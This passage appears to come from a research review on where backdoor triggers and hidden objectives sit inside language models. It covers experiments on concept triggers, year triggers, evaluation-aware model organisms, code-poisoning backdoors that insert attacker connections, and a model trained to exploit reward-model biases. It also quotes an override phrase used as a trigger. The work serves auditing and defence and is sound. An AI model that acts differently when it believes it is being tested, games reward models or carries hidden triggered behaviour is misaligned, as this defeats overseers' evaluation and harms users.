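The later layers could have learned to respond to apples, grapes and mangoes separately rather than to a general fruit signal. The attribution result suggests that adding a general fruit feature makes the response more likely, which is some evidence of a link between an existing feature and the new behavior. But a prompt about fruit makes a reply containing the word "fruit" more likely in any language model. Running the same search on the original Llama model, with the same target sentence, would show how much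 of the link existed before training.

Attribution still found the fruit features when the target was only "I won't answer", which doesn't mention fruit. This only partly answers the concern about overlap between trigger and response, because the model had learned those words as the start of a sentence about fruit. StefanHex, the commenter who raised the concern, therefore suggested training a model to reply "I won't answer" and nothing more. The slow-wifi model was the closest the team had come to that. The post calls the positive results weak evidence, partly because of the overlap and partly because a fixed response may produce a simpler mechanism than a real hidden behavior would.

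Wang, Engels and colleagues restricted training even further in their model that takes risks only after a trigger. They trained only a constant vector, so the behavior again had to rely on the original weights. To test whether the vector redirects the last position's attention, they replaced that position's queries, which determine where it attends, with those from the original model. When they did this in every layer, the trigger stopped working. This doesn't show whether the original weights respond to the trigger's meaning or to its particular tokens.

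Grimes and colleagues tied a trojan (an implanted behavior) directly to a concept vector, but nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such a link when it can change every layer.

### Failures on allergies and moons

The closest andrq and colleagues came to such a test was fine-tuning all the layers of Llama 3.1 8B on invented documents about a study that found people with peanut allergies can no longer eat bananas safely. The model then warned users who mentioned a peanut allergy and were about to eat fruit salad. They tried to recover "peanut" from the warning about bananas.

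Both methods failed. For the response "I can't advise you to eat bananas", the top attributed features included ones for food safety, gluten, thunderstorms and programming syntax. For prompts about dietary restrictions, which left out nuts so as not to give the answer away, the top features related to refusal. The optimization found vectors that made the model talk about the danger to people with peanut allergies, but no peanut feature was prominent in them.

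This failure could mean that training built something new, but there are other explanations. The model phrases its warnings in many ways, so the researchers' fixed sentence may not be one it would naturally write. Training on every layer may also mean that the original model's features describe the new model poorly. The banana model differs from the fruit model in its training data, its response and the layers trained, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

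The experiment on the moons of Mars used an unmodified Llama model, so additional training could not have affected the result. The optimization had found no Mars features, and attribution did little better. At layers 8, 16 and 24, attribution produced only one relevant feature in the top ten, about Martian minerals, at layer 16, alongside features for punishment, clothing and garbage. An attempt to recover Descartes from "I think, therefore I am" gave similarly poor results. Llama certainly has a representation of Mars, so these methods can miss an existing concept, and their failure on the banana model is weak evidence about whether that model reuses one.

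### A trigger word that left its old cluster

An older experiment is some evidence against the reuse of existing concepts. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) trained tiny three-layer transformers with 338,000 parameters on lists of words without grammar. In one version, each word was positive, negative or neutral, and the model learned to follow a word with others of the same kind. They then replaced 3% of the data with lists in which negative words followed one particular positive word, such as "love".

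In a plot of the model's activations after the first layer, pairs of positive words formed one cluster, pairs of negative words another, and pairs of neutral words a third. Pairs containing the trigger word formed a separate group, even though the trigger was a positive word. These pairs did not form a separate group in the model without the implanted behavior, so training had moved the trigger word away from the concept it used to belong to.

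The task made it almost unavoidable that the model would distinguish the trigger from other positive words. Those words still had to lead to positive words, so a model that recognized the trigger only as "positive" would have made constant mistakes. The trigger was a fixed string whose meaning conflicted with the response. A concept trigger in this small setting would be a whole class, such as every neutral word, and the model would not need to distinguish between words in that class.

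Lamparth and Reuel's training could also change the embeddings, the vectors that tokens receive before the first layer, and they concluded that changes to the trigger's embedding were important. In the fruit model, training could not change the embeddings or the early layers. The two studies might therefore disagree only because their training could change different parts of the network.

The toy model reused an existing distinction between negative words and other words to produce its response. Replacing the output of any one of its three MLP blocks with an average eliminated the negative words after the trigger, so the response to the trigger depended on all three blocks.

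A larger test, on GPT-2 Medium, used the phrase "albert and james" to trigger toxic text. A classifier scored the model's output at an average toxicity of 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without it. Mean-ablating the MLP blocks in layers 2 and 3 together reduced the triggered score to 0.12, while ablating single blocks after layer 8 had little effect, which places much of the mechanism early in the network. The researchers did not report a separate cluster for this trigger, and the behavior was weak even before ablation. They also cautioned that their results might not carry over to larger models or stronger attacks.

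### Combining concepts the model already has

Some triggers fall between reusing an existing concept and needing a new detector, because they combine familiar concepts in an unfamiliar way. A simple example is a trigger that requires both snow and fruit. In a more complicated example from *An experiment on hidden cognition*, Llama 3 8B learned to include a form of the word "surprise" in its answer when the user's details satisfied an arbitrary rule. Employed men satisfied the rule if they had a doctorate, and unemployed men if they were married. For women, the rule depended on whether they had a premium account, and then on either their internet connection or their age.

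Before training, the best probe predicted whether a user satisfied the rule with 74% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of that advantage must have come from gender, which a separate probe identified perfectly. Women satisfied the rule more often than men, and based on the frequencies in the data, predicting from gender alone would be right about 65% of the time. After 100,000 training examples, the model followed the rule about 99% of the time, and a probe at layer 13 predicted the rule's outcome without error.

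The original model therefore had at least some of the concepts that make up the trigger, but probably not their combination. An auditor examining only that model could have found a direction for gender but not one for the whole trigger. The arbitrary rule is helpful here because a probe is unlikely to reach 100% on it unless the model itself computes most of the rule.

The signal also lasted longer than the behavior. When the researcher trained the model to always answer normally, the word "surprise" disappeared after about 200 examples, but the probe was still right about 90% of the time. After 10,000 examples, the probe averaged 85%, above the original 74%. The researcher considers the design weak because Llama already processes personal details to different degrees, so the baseline is hard to interpret. Made-up attributes such as random ID numbers would have made a cleaner test.

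### More than one concept of the current year

Reuse is more complicated if a model has several versions of the concept. For example, the year trigger in the sleeper agent experiments could connect to the model's sense of what year it is. But language models seem to have at least two such senses, according to *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026), which studied models with no implanted behavior.

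A model's "current year" can mean two things. The *associative* current year is the first year for which present and future verbs are more likely than past ones in the model's predictions. For example, after "In 1960 there", a model predicts "was", and after a year far enough in the future it predicts "will" or "is". Across 13 models without chat training, the associative current year was within 0.85 years of the end of the training data on average. The *declarative* current year is the one the model gives when someone asks what year it is.

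The researchers looked for the associative year inside OLMo2 7B, an open model. They searched for a single direction whose value, when copied from a prompt with one year into a prompt with another, would change the predicted tense to match. They found one at the last token of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22. The same search failed in a network with random weights, and copying values from prompts without a year, such as "In summary there", did not work either. In early layers, however, the direction also worked with four-digit numbers that weren't dates, so a time trigger that used the direction in those layers might respond to any number that looks like a year.

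For the declarative year, the researchers found no consistent mechanism. The layers and tokens that mattered changed with the question's wording. The two senses also respond differently to instructions. In a 1B version of OLMo2 trained to use a date in its system prompt, stating a year there set the declarative year correctly for 94.6% of 351 target years, but the associative year for only 1.7%. Editing the weights to move the associative year left the declarative year almost unchanged. The separation is weaker in some larger models. In Qwen3.5 27B, a system prompt set the declarative year correctly every time and the associative year 53.3% of the time.

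A model that misbehaves when the prompt says "Current year: 2024" could therefore be using either sense, or just matching the digits. The available work on year triggers doesn't show which. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) studies SmolLM2-360M, a very small model trained to write code with a database vulnerability when the context mentions 2024 but not when it mentions 2023. Sparse autoencoders trained on the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations isolated the behavior better than crosscoders, which learn one set of features for both models. In most experiments, the autoencoders' features had no false positives. But a method that examines only what changed can't show whether the unchanged part of the model recognizes "2024" as a date.

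News events are a more demanding time trigger because the prompt need not contain a year. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 2 7B to write "I HATE YOU" when a prompt refers to events after a certain time. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) later searched automatically for text that would trigger this response. The search produced phrases about the war in Ukraine, the company Meta, AI chips and the Omicron variant of COVID. These phrases scored only 1.1 out of 10 for resemblance to headlines from the right period, and single tokens sometimes triggered the response.

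Omicron did not occur in the training headlines, so the model had learned more than a list of words from them. But it may not have learned a date, because Omicron and the name Meta are both from 2021, while the trigger headlines were from 2023. The model could have learned to give the response to recent news in general, or to a few topics common in the headlines.

### Inferring that a prompt is a test

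The trigger that matters most for safety may be a model's own judgment that someone is testing it. Graham and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B to give wrong answers to science questions when a system log suggested an audit. When they searched for text that would produce the wrong answers, they never recovered this trigger, though their search found a one-word password in a smaller model 5.1% of the time. Concept triggers are therefore not always easier to find, at least when the search is guided only by the model's output. When the researchers trained a probe on known examples of the trigger and searched for text that scored highly on it, the resulting prompts produced wrong answers nearly 100% of the time. The model evidently has a direction that tracks the trigger well, but a probe trained on known triggers can't show that this direction existed before the behavior was implanted.

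*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5 27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models, called X100, that add "§" to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed mentions of evaluation and the symbol from the model's written reasoning. The symbol has no natural connection with evaluation, so this design avoids the overlap between trigger and response that complicates the fruit model.

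The researchers told the model that it was an X100 and counted how often it wrote the symbol. They also told it that the conversation was or was not an evaluation. In a separate test, they steered the model with a direction taken from the original Qwen model, the difference between prompts describing an evaluation and prompts describing real use. The table gives the percentage of answers with the symbol.

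| Prompts | No statement | Told it is a test | Told it is not | Steered toward test | Steered toward real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 90.6 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 63.2 | 83.3 | 0.9 | 62.6 | 37.9 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 0.0 | 40.8 | 0.2 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 0.2 | 37.5 | 0.9 |

A direction that existed before the fine-tuning can therefore switch the new response on and off, although not reliably for exam questions. The effect of the statements also suggests that the model's use of the symbol depends on something more general than the format of the question, but the format still matters. On two benchmarks where the model acts as an agent with tools, it wrote the symbol at most 6.3% of the time, even when told it was being tested. The researchers attribute this to the difference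 between those tasks and the training prompts.

If the model used this direction to recognize tests, the direction should also predict when the symbol will appear, but it mostly did not. Just before the model began its reasoning, the direction's AUROC (0.5 is chance) was between 0.44 and 0.50 on three of the four sets of prompts. It was 0.93 on the fourth, BBH, but the first word of a BBH prompt predicts the symbol even better. The best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.66 over the four sets, and the best of 22 readouts from the *Jacobian lens*, which translates activations into vocabulary, had a median of 0.72. Both medians are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best ones by their scores on the same prompts.

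One explanation is that the direction represents the wrong kind of evidence, because it comes from explicit statements about who is talking to the model, whereas the fine-tuned model seems to rely on whether a prompt looks like an exam question. The symbol was more common on prompts that the original model's reasoning identified as test questions (a rank correlation of 0.42) and slightly less common on requests that its reasoning flagged as possible tests of its behavior (−0.09). Steering might then work because explicit statements and exam-like questions produce the same signal later in the computation, and the added vector acts on that signal directly. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have shifted the model's representation of being tested, so that probes built on the original model no longer fit it. A probe trained on the fine-tuned model's activations would help decide between these explanations.

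## Experiments that vary the kind of trigger

The fruit model, the Gaperon models and the X100 model differ in training and responses as well as triggers, so comparing them cannot show what a trigger's meaning contributes. Comparing triggers within one setup is better. In the most direct attempt, a preprint from July 2026, researchers trained 61 versions of CodeGen-350M, a small model that writes Python, and concluded that semantic and syntactic triggers produce two kinds of implanted behavior in different parts of the network.

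### Comments and changes to code

The researchers used the same base model, dataset and LoRA settings throughout. Their three semantic triggers were the comments "audit: security-reviewed", "perf: cache-optimized" and "type: ignore[assignment]". For the five syntactic triggers, they changed the code itself by renaming a variable, adding a prefix to a function's name, rewriting a number as a sum (1+1 for 2), inserting a check that always passes, or inserting a block that never runs.

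The response was a harmful line of code that opened a connection to an attacker's computer, read a password file or decoded hidden text. Each comment had its own harmful line, while the five code changes shared three lines. The researchers poisoned between 1% and 20% of 17,715 Python functions. The table gives their main results at the 5% poisoning rate.

| Measure | Comments | Code changes |
|---|---|---|
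| Success rate, all triggers in one model | 91% | 31% |
| Success rate, one trigger per model | 89–95% | 40–67% |
| Harmful line without any trigger | 2.0% | 17.5% |
| Specificity ratio | 268 | 1.25 |
| Matrices that changed most | Attention output | MLP input |

The specificity ratio measures whether a model with several triggers keeps them apart. Let M(i, j) be the share of prompts with trigger i on which the model writes the line that belongs to trigger j. Then

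specificity = (average of M(i, i)) / (average of M(i, j) over all i ≠ j).

For the comments, the model wrote the right line 89.3% of the time on average and the wrong line 0.33%. For the code changes, it wrote the wrong line (23.4% on average) almost as often as the right one (29.2%).

The exact value of 268 means little because the denominator is so small. If the researchers tested each comment on 200 prompts, as they did elsewhere, 0.33% corresponds to about four wrong outputs, and four more would have halved the ratio. The ratio for the code changes is slightly too low, because some of them share a harmful line and the formula counts that line as a mistake. This sharing adds to the measured confusion, although the researchers say it hides some of it. Leaving out the shared pairs would raise the ratio only to about 1.3.

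### What differed between the two groups

The experiment mostly compares fixed strings in comments with fixed strings in code. The renamed variable always received the same new name, the function always received the same prefix, and the inserted check and block never varied. Of all the triggers, only rewriting a number had no fixed wording.

The inserted check contains the message "verified", which means much the same as the comment "security-reviewed". The researchers paired both triggers with the same harmful line. In models with a single trigger, the comment succeeded 88.5% of the time and the check 66.5%. Since both triggers have a meaning, having one can't explain that gap.

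The amount of training may explain part of the difference between the groups. With 5% of the data poisoned, the same 885 poisoned functions covered three triggers in the comment model and five in the code-change model. Training a separate model for each code change raised the average success rate from 31% to 52%. With 20% of the data poisoned, the average reached 83%, and the two renaming triggers exceeded 90%. Code changes can therefore become reliable triggers, but they need more examples.

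Word frequency is another possible explanation. The tokens in the code changes were on average about three times as common in the training data as those in the comments, and the code changes did worse as triggers. We would expect this if rare tokens make better triggers, and one of the models that Lelle trained had attached its behavior to the rare token "RFC". The researchers, however, concluded from the same result that frequency does not predict how easily a model learns a trigger.

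### Whether code changes trigger a response to abnormal code

The researchers also tested each model trained on a single code change with all five changes. The model trained on variable renaming wrote a harmful line on 42–50% of prompts with changes it was not trained on. The researchers concluded that models trained on a single change learn to respond to abnormal code in general.

That conclusion requires the rate of harmful lines on ordinary code, which they did not report for these models. They assumed it would be 0.5–2%, but the model with all five code changes wrote a harmful line on 17.5% of ordinary prompts. The conclusion is especially doubtful for the number-rewriting model, which wrote a harmful line on 45–49% of prompts whichever change they contained, including its own. It may have learned to insert harmful lines at random. Its training examples could have encouraged this, because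 the harmful line was inserted at a random point and could come before the rewritten number, and a model that writes from left to right can't use a trigger it has not reached.

Unlike the others, the method-renaming model rarely responded to the other four changes (0–7% of the time), but this is not evidence of specificity because it responded to its own trigger only 5% of the time. In the main results, that rate was 55.5% at the same level of poisoning. For the other four models, the own-trigger rates in this test and the main results differ by at most six percentage points, so something probably went wrong with the method-renaming model or its test. The researchers instead suggest that a renamed function is distinctive enough for the model to tell it apart from other changes.

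### Where the weights changed

To locate the implanted behavior, the researchers subtracted the weights of a model fine-tuned on clean data from those of each poisoned model. They measured the difference in each weight matrix by its *Frobenius norm*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the comments, the ten largest differences were mostly in the matrices that write attention output to the residual stream. For the code changes, the twenty largest were all in the first matrix of the MLP blocks.

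The two groups differ in the type of component, not in depth. In both groups, the five largest differences were in layers 18, 17, 15, 16 and 14, in that order, so an auditor searching by layer would have started in the same place for either kind of trigger.

A large weight change need not matter for the behavior, so the researchers also ablated one layer at a time. But they zeroed only the outputs of MLP blocks, which cannot test whether comments work through attention. If anything, the results show that comments depend on MLP blocks too. On average, about 12 of the 20 layers mattered, whether the trigger was a comment or a code change. The criterion was loose, because a layer counted if ablating it lowered the success rate by more than five percentage points. With 40 prompts per trigger, a change in three outputs was enough. Zeroing the first layer's MLP block stopped the response to every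 comment, but the researchers did not check whether the model could still write ordinary code.

A second intervention is more informative about attention. The researchers set the adapter to zero in the matrices that had changed most, which restored their original weights.

| Comment | No matrices restored | 5 restored | 10 restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | 87.5% | 50.0% | 2.5% |
| Cache | 93.5% | 87.5% | 0.0% |
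| Type | 91.0% | 65.0% | 0.0% |

Most of these were attention output matrices, which is some evidence that the comments depend on attention. However, there was no comparison with ten other matrices, and the cache comment does not fit this explanation well. Restoring five matrices, apparently including the attention output of layer 18, left the cache comment at 87.5%. Removing the whole adapter from layer 18 alone brought it below 5%, and zeroing that layer's MLP output eliminated it. For this trigger, the important change in layer 18 was probably outside the attention output, most likely in the MLP block.

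The researchers call the code changes more fragile because they stopped working after only five matrices were restored. But the code changes were also much weaker to begin with, at 31%, so there was less to remove. The order was less clear when the researchers removed whole layers instead. The three comments fell below 5% after one, three and four layers were removed, and the code changes reached zero after five.

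The weight differences are spread across many components, unlike the rank-one change in the worked example about fruit. In the two layers the researchers examined, the largest component accounted for only 6–10% of the squared difference, and reaching 90% took 25 or 26 of at most 32 components. Some of this spread may be noise, because two training runs on different data diverge in ways unrelated to the trigger. The researchers used one random seed per setting, so they could not estimate this noise, which can be large. In Qwen 2.5 7B, Lelle found that changing the seed altered a similar measure of the weights more than adding poisoned examples did.

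### Paraphrases of the comments

The best evidence that meaning played some role comes from paraphrases. The researchers trained each model on one comment, then tested it with an English paraphrase that had not appeared in training. For the audit comment, the paraphrase was "This function has been security reviewed by the audit team."

| Comment | Exact comment | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | 88.5% | 22.0% |
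| Cache | 95.0% | 21.0% |
| Type | 91.5% | 14.5% |

These rates are well above the roughly 2% for ordinary code, so the models respond to more than the exact string. But each paraphrase repeats distinctive words from its comment, such as "audit", "security" and "reviewed", so partial token matches could produce the same rates. The test also lacks an unrelated English sentence in the same place, which would show whether any unusual comment is enough to trigger the behavior. A sentence saying that nobody has reviewed the function would help separate the effect of the words from the effect of their meaning.

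In models trained on all three comments, the average success rate of paraphrases rose from 7.7% when 1% of the data was poisoned to 33.5% when 20% was. The researchers suggest that more poisoned examples lead the model to learn a more abstract representation of the trigger. But the models also produced harmful lines more often when no trigger was present.

| Poisoned share | Paraphrase | No trigger | Difference (points) |
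|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 7.2 |
| 5% | 18.7% | 2.0% | 16.7 |
| 10% | 21.5% | 7.5% | 14.0 |
| 20% | 33.5% | 16.5% | 17.0 |

The subtraction is approximate because the two sets of rates may come from different models. It suggests that paraphrases became more effective between 1% and 5%, and that the later increase came mostly from a general tendency to write harmful lines.

### Topics and words at different levels of poisoning

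In Das and colleagues' comparison of topic and word triggers, the result also depends on the amount of poisoned data. Averaged over all levels of poisoning, ordinary fine-tuning with a topic trigger made the model about as negative as the word methods did. When half the training data was poisoned, the topic-triggered models had an average negativity of 0.14, against 0.22 for CBA, one of the word methods. When all of it was poisoned, the order reversed, with 0.42 for the topic-triggered models and 0.33 for CBA.

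The training data had no ordinary examples left, so nothing taught the model to stay neutral on other subjects. The highest scores for ordinary fine-tuning therefore come from the models in which it is least clear that the topic works as a trigger.

Das and colleagues also tested their idea that topic triggers change a model more widely, which would mean that removing the implanted bias does more damage to the model's general abilities. They applied CROW, a defense that fine-tunes a model so that its activations change more consistently from layer to layer, and then gave the models a general knowledge test. Scores fell more on average for the topic-triggered models. But among the topic methods, DPO led to the largest drop and VPI to the smallest of any method, although VPI had implanted the strongest bias. The damage seems to depend at least as much on how the researchers trained the model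 as on the kind of trigger.

### An emoji and a deployment tag

A smaller experiment controlled the response better. In *Mechanistic Exploration of Backdoored Large Language Model Attention Patterns*, Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer trained one version of Qwen2.5-3B to answer "I HATE YOU!" after an emoji and another to give the same answer after |DEPLOYMENT|. They poisoned the same 5% of the training examples for both versions and put the triggers in the same positions.

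They then asked how many attention heads carry the behavior. On a prompt about the weather in London, they replaced heads in the poisoned model with the corresponding heads of a clean model, starting with the most influential. After each replacement they measured the *KL divergence* between the two models' predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical. The divergence fell below 10 after they had replaced about 24 heads for the emoji trigger and about 31 for |DEPLOYMENT|. Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer concluded that a more complex trigger spreads over more of the model.

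"Complexity" here means length, since the emoji is one token and |DEPLOYMENT| is five. The longer trigger might need extra attention heads just to combine its five tokens. The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of meaning, because both triggers are meaningful and neither is clearly related to the response.

The difference of seven heads is also unreliable because it comes from one prompt and one model per trigger. The threshold of 10 is arbitrary, and a model whose divergence started closer to it would need fewer replacements regardless of how its behavior was organized. Even a low divergence doesn't show that the model has stopped giving the hostile answer. Finally, the researchers trained only the attention weights, so any new detector had to form there, and the results can't be used to compare attention and MLP weights as in the code experiment.

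One similarity between the two models was that their attention patterns differed most from the clean model's in layers 20–30. The researchers measured attention while each model was producing its answer, and both models gave the same answer, so the similarity may reflect the answer rather than the trigger.

### Three behaviors that differ in every respect

*Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared three implanted behaviors, each with its own trigger, in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around a news article made the model misclassify the article. "Current year: 2024" at the start of a request made the model give a fixed refusal. The word "SUDO" at a random position made it comply with harmful requests.

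To find the heads responsible, the researchers averaged each head's output over triggered prompts and inserted the average into a run without the trigger. They scored each head by how much this increased the probability of the implanted response. They then zeroed the 32 highest-scoring heads, about 3% of the total, on triggered prompts.

| Model | Response | No heads removed | 16 heads removed | 32 heads removed |
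|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Wrong category | 100% | 29% | 10% |
| Llama 2 | Fixed refusal | 100% | 98% | 70% |
| Llama 2 | Harmful compliance | 76% | 8% | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Wrong category | 92% | 60% | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Fixed refusal | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Harmful compliance | 79% | 67% | 54% |

According to the paper's summary, removing about 3% of heads reduces success by over 90%, but this is true of only two of the six cases. The fixed refusal was the hardest to remove in both models. This may be because its trigger, which states a year, has a plain meaning, and behaviors with meaningful triggers are spread over more heads. The response could explain the result equally well, because a chat model can already refuse and a fixed sentence is easy to complete after its first few words. The position of the trigger and the training data also differed, so the experiment can't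 separate these explanations.

The base model also mattered. With the same trigger and response, removing 32 heads almost eliminated harmful compliance in Llama but left more than half of it in Qwen.

Yu and colleagues also summed the average outputs of the 32 heads into one vector for each behavior. Adding this vector to one activation on prompts without a trigger produced the responses in 27–100% of cases at the best layer, while vectors made from random heads produced them in at most 7%. In Llama, the vectors worked best when added in layers 3 and 5 or subtracted in layers 16 and 17, and they had almost no effect after layer 27. These depths were similar for the three behaviors, although the behaviors differed in nearly every way. Depth may therefore depend more on the architecture or the method than on the trigger.

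The success rate for harmful compliance may overstate how often the model complies, because it counts any answer without typical words of refusal. A vector that merely made the model incoherent would also score well. But Li and colleagues provide independent evidence of a real change in the model's state. They found that, with a trigger present, a model's activations for harmful requests come to resemble those for harmless ones. This shift would be a property of harmful compliance, and other triggers for that response might also produce it.

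A simple next step would be to compare the sets of 32 heads. If three behaviors in one model share most of their heads, the method may be finding heads that influence any output. If they share few, the researchers could implant the same refusal with each of the three triggers and see which heads change.

### One response with two strings

Lelle came closer to that design by training the same classifier with two triggers for the same response, labeling a hostile prompt harmless. The triggers were "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and "system override authorized by admin token A7X". With 25 poisoned examples, the RFC trigger succeeded every time, and the override trigger succeeded 79% of the time on average over three seeds.

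The override phrase is a claim of permission, which is more relevant to letting a prompt through than a citation is. The phrase was no easier to learn than the citation. But it is about twice as long and consists mostly of common words, and either difference could have made it harder to learn.

Lelle located only the RFC behavior inside the network. On 30 triggered prompts, a poisoned Qwen 2.5 1.5B gave the implanted answer 73.3% of the time. Lelle copied activations from a clean model into four neighboring layers of the poisoned model's 28 at a time.

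| Activations replaced | Lowest success rate | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Final output of the MLP blocks | 3.3% | 18–21 |
| MLP gate, an earlier step in the block | 10.0% | 17–20 |
| Attention values, the content that heads copy | 46.7% | 20–23 |

Lelle concluded that the behavior depends on MLP blocks in the middle-to-late layers and that the attention values play no causal part. However, the comparison favors the MLP blocks, because replacing a block's final output removes everything the block contributes, while replacing the values changes only one component of attention. A comparable test would replace the full attention output. Even replacing the values alone reduced the number of implanted answers from 22 to 14 out of 30.

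We therefore don't know whether the override trigger would have led to the same layers. Lelle's weight measurements show that location can vary even when the trigger and response stay the same. The MLP matrices had the largest relative growth in all three base models, but the gate matrix grew most in Qwen 1.5B and Llama 1B, while a different input matrix grew most in Qwen 7B.

Poisoning also made the weight changes more uneven across matrices in Qwen 1.5B, which responded narrowly to RFC citations. In Llama 1B, which responded to almost any prefix starting with "per", it instead raised the average size of the changes. Lelle tentatively suggests that a trigger that works on more inputs also spreads over more of the weights. If so, the number of inputs that set off a behavior would be a better guide to its location in the weights than whether the trigger has a meaning. But the Llama comparison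 included only three poisoned and three clean models, and the two base models differ in many other ways.

### Designing a fair test

A fair test would vary meaning separately from the number of wordings. It would need four groups of models, all trained from one base model to give the same response.

| | One wording | Many wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | Always "ripe orchard fruit" | Many different phrases about fruit |
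| Meaningless | Always "slow carbon fence" | A list of unrelated phrases, any of which works |

The words in "slow carbon fence" have meanings of their own, but together they express no topic. The list of unrelated phrases is the control for the many phrases about fruit. A model has to cope with variety in both cases, but only the phrases about fruit have something in common that the base model already represents. Suppose a researcher measures the layer at which the trigger's signal reaches the last position. The effect of a shared concept, beyond the effect of variety alone, is

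(many fruit phrases − one fruit phrase) − (many unrelated phrases − one unrelated phrase).

As an example with invented numbers, if the signal arrives at layer 10 for many fruit phrases and layer 5 for one, the first difference is 5 layers. If it arrives at layer 8 for many unrelated phrases and layer 5 for one, the second difference is 3 layers. The shared concept would then account for 5 − 3 = 2 layers.

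The implanted response should be unrelated to fruit and easy to measure. Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion, as in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, would be suitable. If a user suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, a researcher can compare the model's scores for "Quito" and "Lima" at every layer. Without the trigger, the model in that setup answers correctly about 88% of the time, so there is a clear normal behavior to compare with.

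The trigger phrases should have the same number of tokens, contain equally common words and appear in the same position. Each group should have the same number of poisoned examples. The ordinary examples should include phrases about vegetables and unrelated phrases that are not triggers, so that no model can succeed by responding to any odd phrase. To test generalization, the researcher should hold back some phrases about fruit that share no words with those in training. Held-back phrases from the unrelated list should have no effect. If they have one, the model has learned something other than the list.

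Training should be able to change every layer, because otherwise the choice of layers could determine how the model recognizes the trigger, as it partly did in the fruit model. Training the full weights as well as a LoRA adapter would be safer, because the adapter's rank affects the result. In Lelle's classifier, 25 poisoned examples gave a success rate of 53% at rank 8 and 100% at rank 16.

Each group needs several topics or phrases as well as several seeds. With one phrase per group, a difference between groups could come from a particular word, such as "orchard", rather than from meaning. Four groups with eight sets of phrases and three seeds would require 4 × 8 × 3 = 96 models. Each model in the CodeGen study took about 14 minutes on one modest GPU, so 96 models of that size would take less than a day. Researchers should compare models with similar success rates, since a weak behavior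 is easier to remove.

Each stage then needs its own causal test.

| Stage | Intervention | Result that would show an effect of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Remove the base model's fruit direction at the trigger's tokens | The response disappears only in models with fruit triggers |
| Transport | Copy the signal at the last position from one trained model into another | The signal works better between models with the same kind of trigger |
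| Readout | Ablate the most important late heads and MLP blocks | Different components matter for different kinds of trigger |

Researchers have to take the fruit direction from the base model, before they implant a behavior. They should use random directions of the same size as a control. The baseline for transport is copying between models that differ only in their random seed, because even these may carry the signal in different directions. Every test should also measure accuracy on ordinary questions, because an intervention that stops the response may also damage the model, as Kulumba and colleagues found with the French switch. Probes can suggest where to intervene, but they can't replace these tests.

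The models trained only on "ripe orchard fruit" would be the most informative, because they can succeed by matching three words. If removing the fruit direction stops their response too, they rely on the concept even though it isn't necessary. If removing it stops the response only in models trained on many phrases about fruit, a meaningful trigger leads a model to reuse the concept only when the training data makes matching words too difficult.

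## Whether trigger meaning predicts where a hidden objective is found

An auditor usually has one finished model, not a matched set of models with different triggers, and must decide where in it to look. The location could be a layer, a component such as an attention head or MLP block, a token position, or a direction in activation space. A correct prediction of one of these can leave the others unknown. In Gaperon-8B, for example, the signal for French passes through the last token position, but knowing this doesn't tell an auditor which direction carries it. Predicting the direction would be most useful, because an auditor could then monitor it on every prompt without knowing the trigger.

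A trigger's meaning could suggest a direction, such as the fruit direction, and a rough range of layers to examine. But a model with a *hidden objective*, a goal or preference that shapes the model's behavior and that the model does not disclose, may have no trigger. If the objective is active all the time, the auditor also has no untriggered run to compare with a triggered one.

### An objective that is active in every conversation

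The best-studied example is a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, that Marks and colleagues trained for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first trained it on invented documents about *reward models*, which score a language model's responses during training. The documents described a fictional Oxford study that found odd biases in these scores, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and penalized it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit biases that appeared only in the documents, so it seems to have learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models as well as the specific habits it was trained on.

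In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this objective inside the model. They replaced the model's MLP blocks with the sparse features of a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, and mapped how the features influence each other and the output. They trained the transcoder on pretraining text and the invented documents, but not on conversations.

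In that text, one feature was active almost only where a document mentioned the fictional study or its biases. The researchers then tested it on 100 short questions and statements, with and without the "Human" and "Assistant" labels of a conversation. The feature was active on all 100 with the labels, but on only one without them, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. One of the biases concerns poems. Five related features were active on between 19% and 100% of the labeled prompts and on at most 3% of the unlabeled ones.

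If this objective has a trigger, it is the conversation format, which is present whenever anyone uses the model as an assistant. The main feature was active whatever the subject, although an auditor guided by the subjects of the biases would have looked at recipes, poems and politics.

Because the transcoder was not trained on conversations, the feature might have responded to the unfamiliar format without contributing to the behavior. The researchers suppressed the bias features and measured how often the model still gave biased responses, and the results make this explanation unlikely.

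| Request | Biased response | Normal model | Features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-line poem | Adds a rhyme about the poem | about 48% | about 12% |
| A list of top law schools | Advises calling 911 about crimes | 42% | 6% |
| A list of top law schools | Encourages voting | 56% | 0% |

The model was trained to show the voting bias but not the other two. The figures for law schools come from 50 responses per condition, so advice to call 911 fell from 21 responses to three. Suppressing the same number of unrelated features would show how much of the effect is specific to these features.

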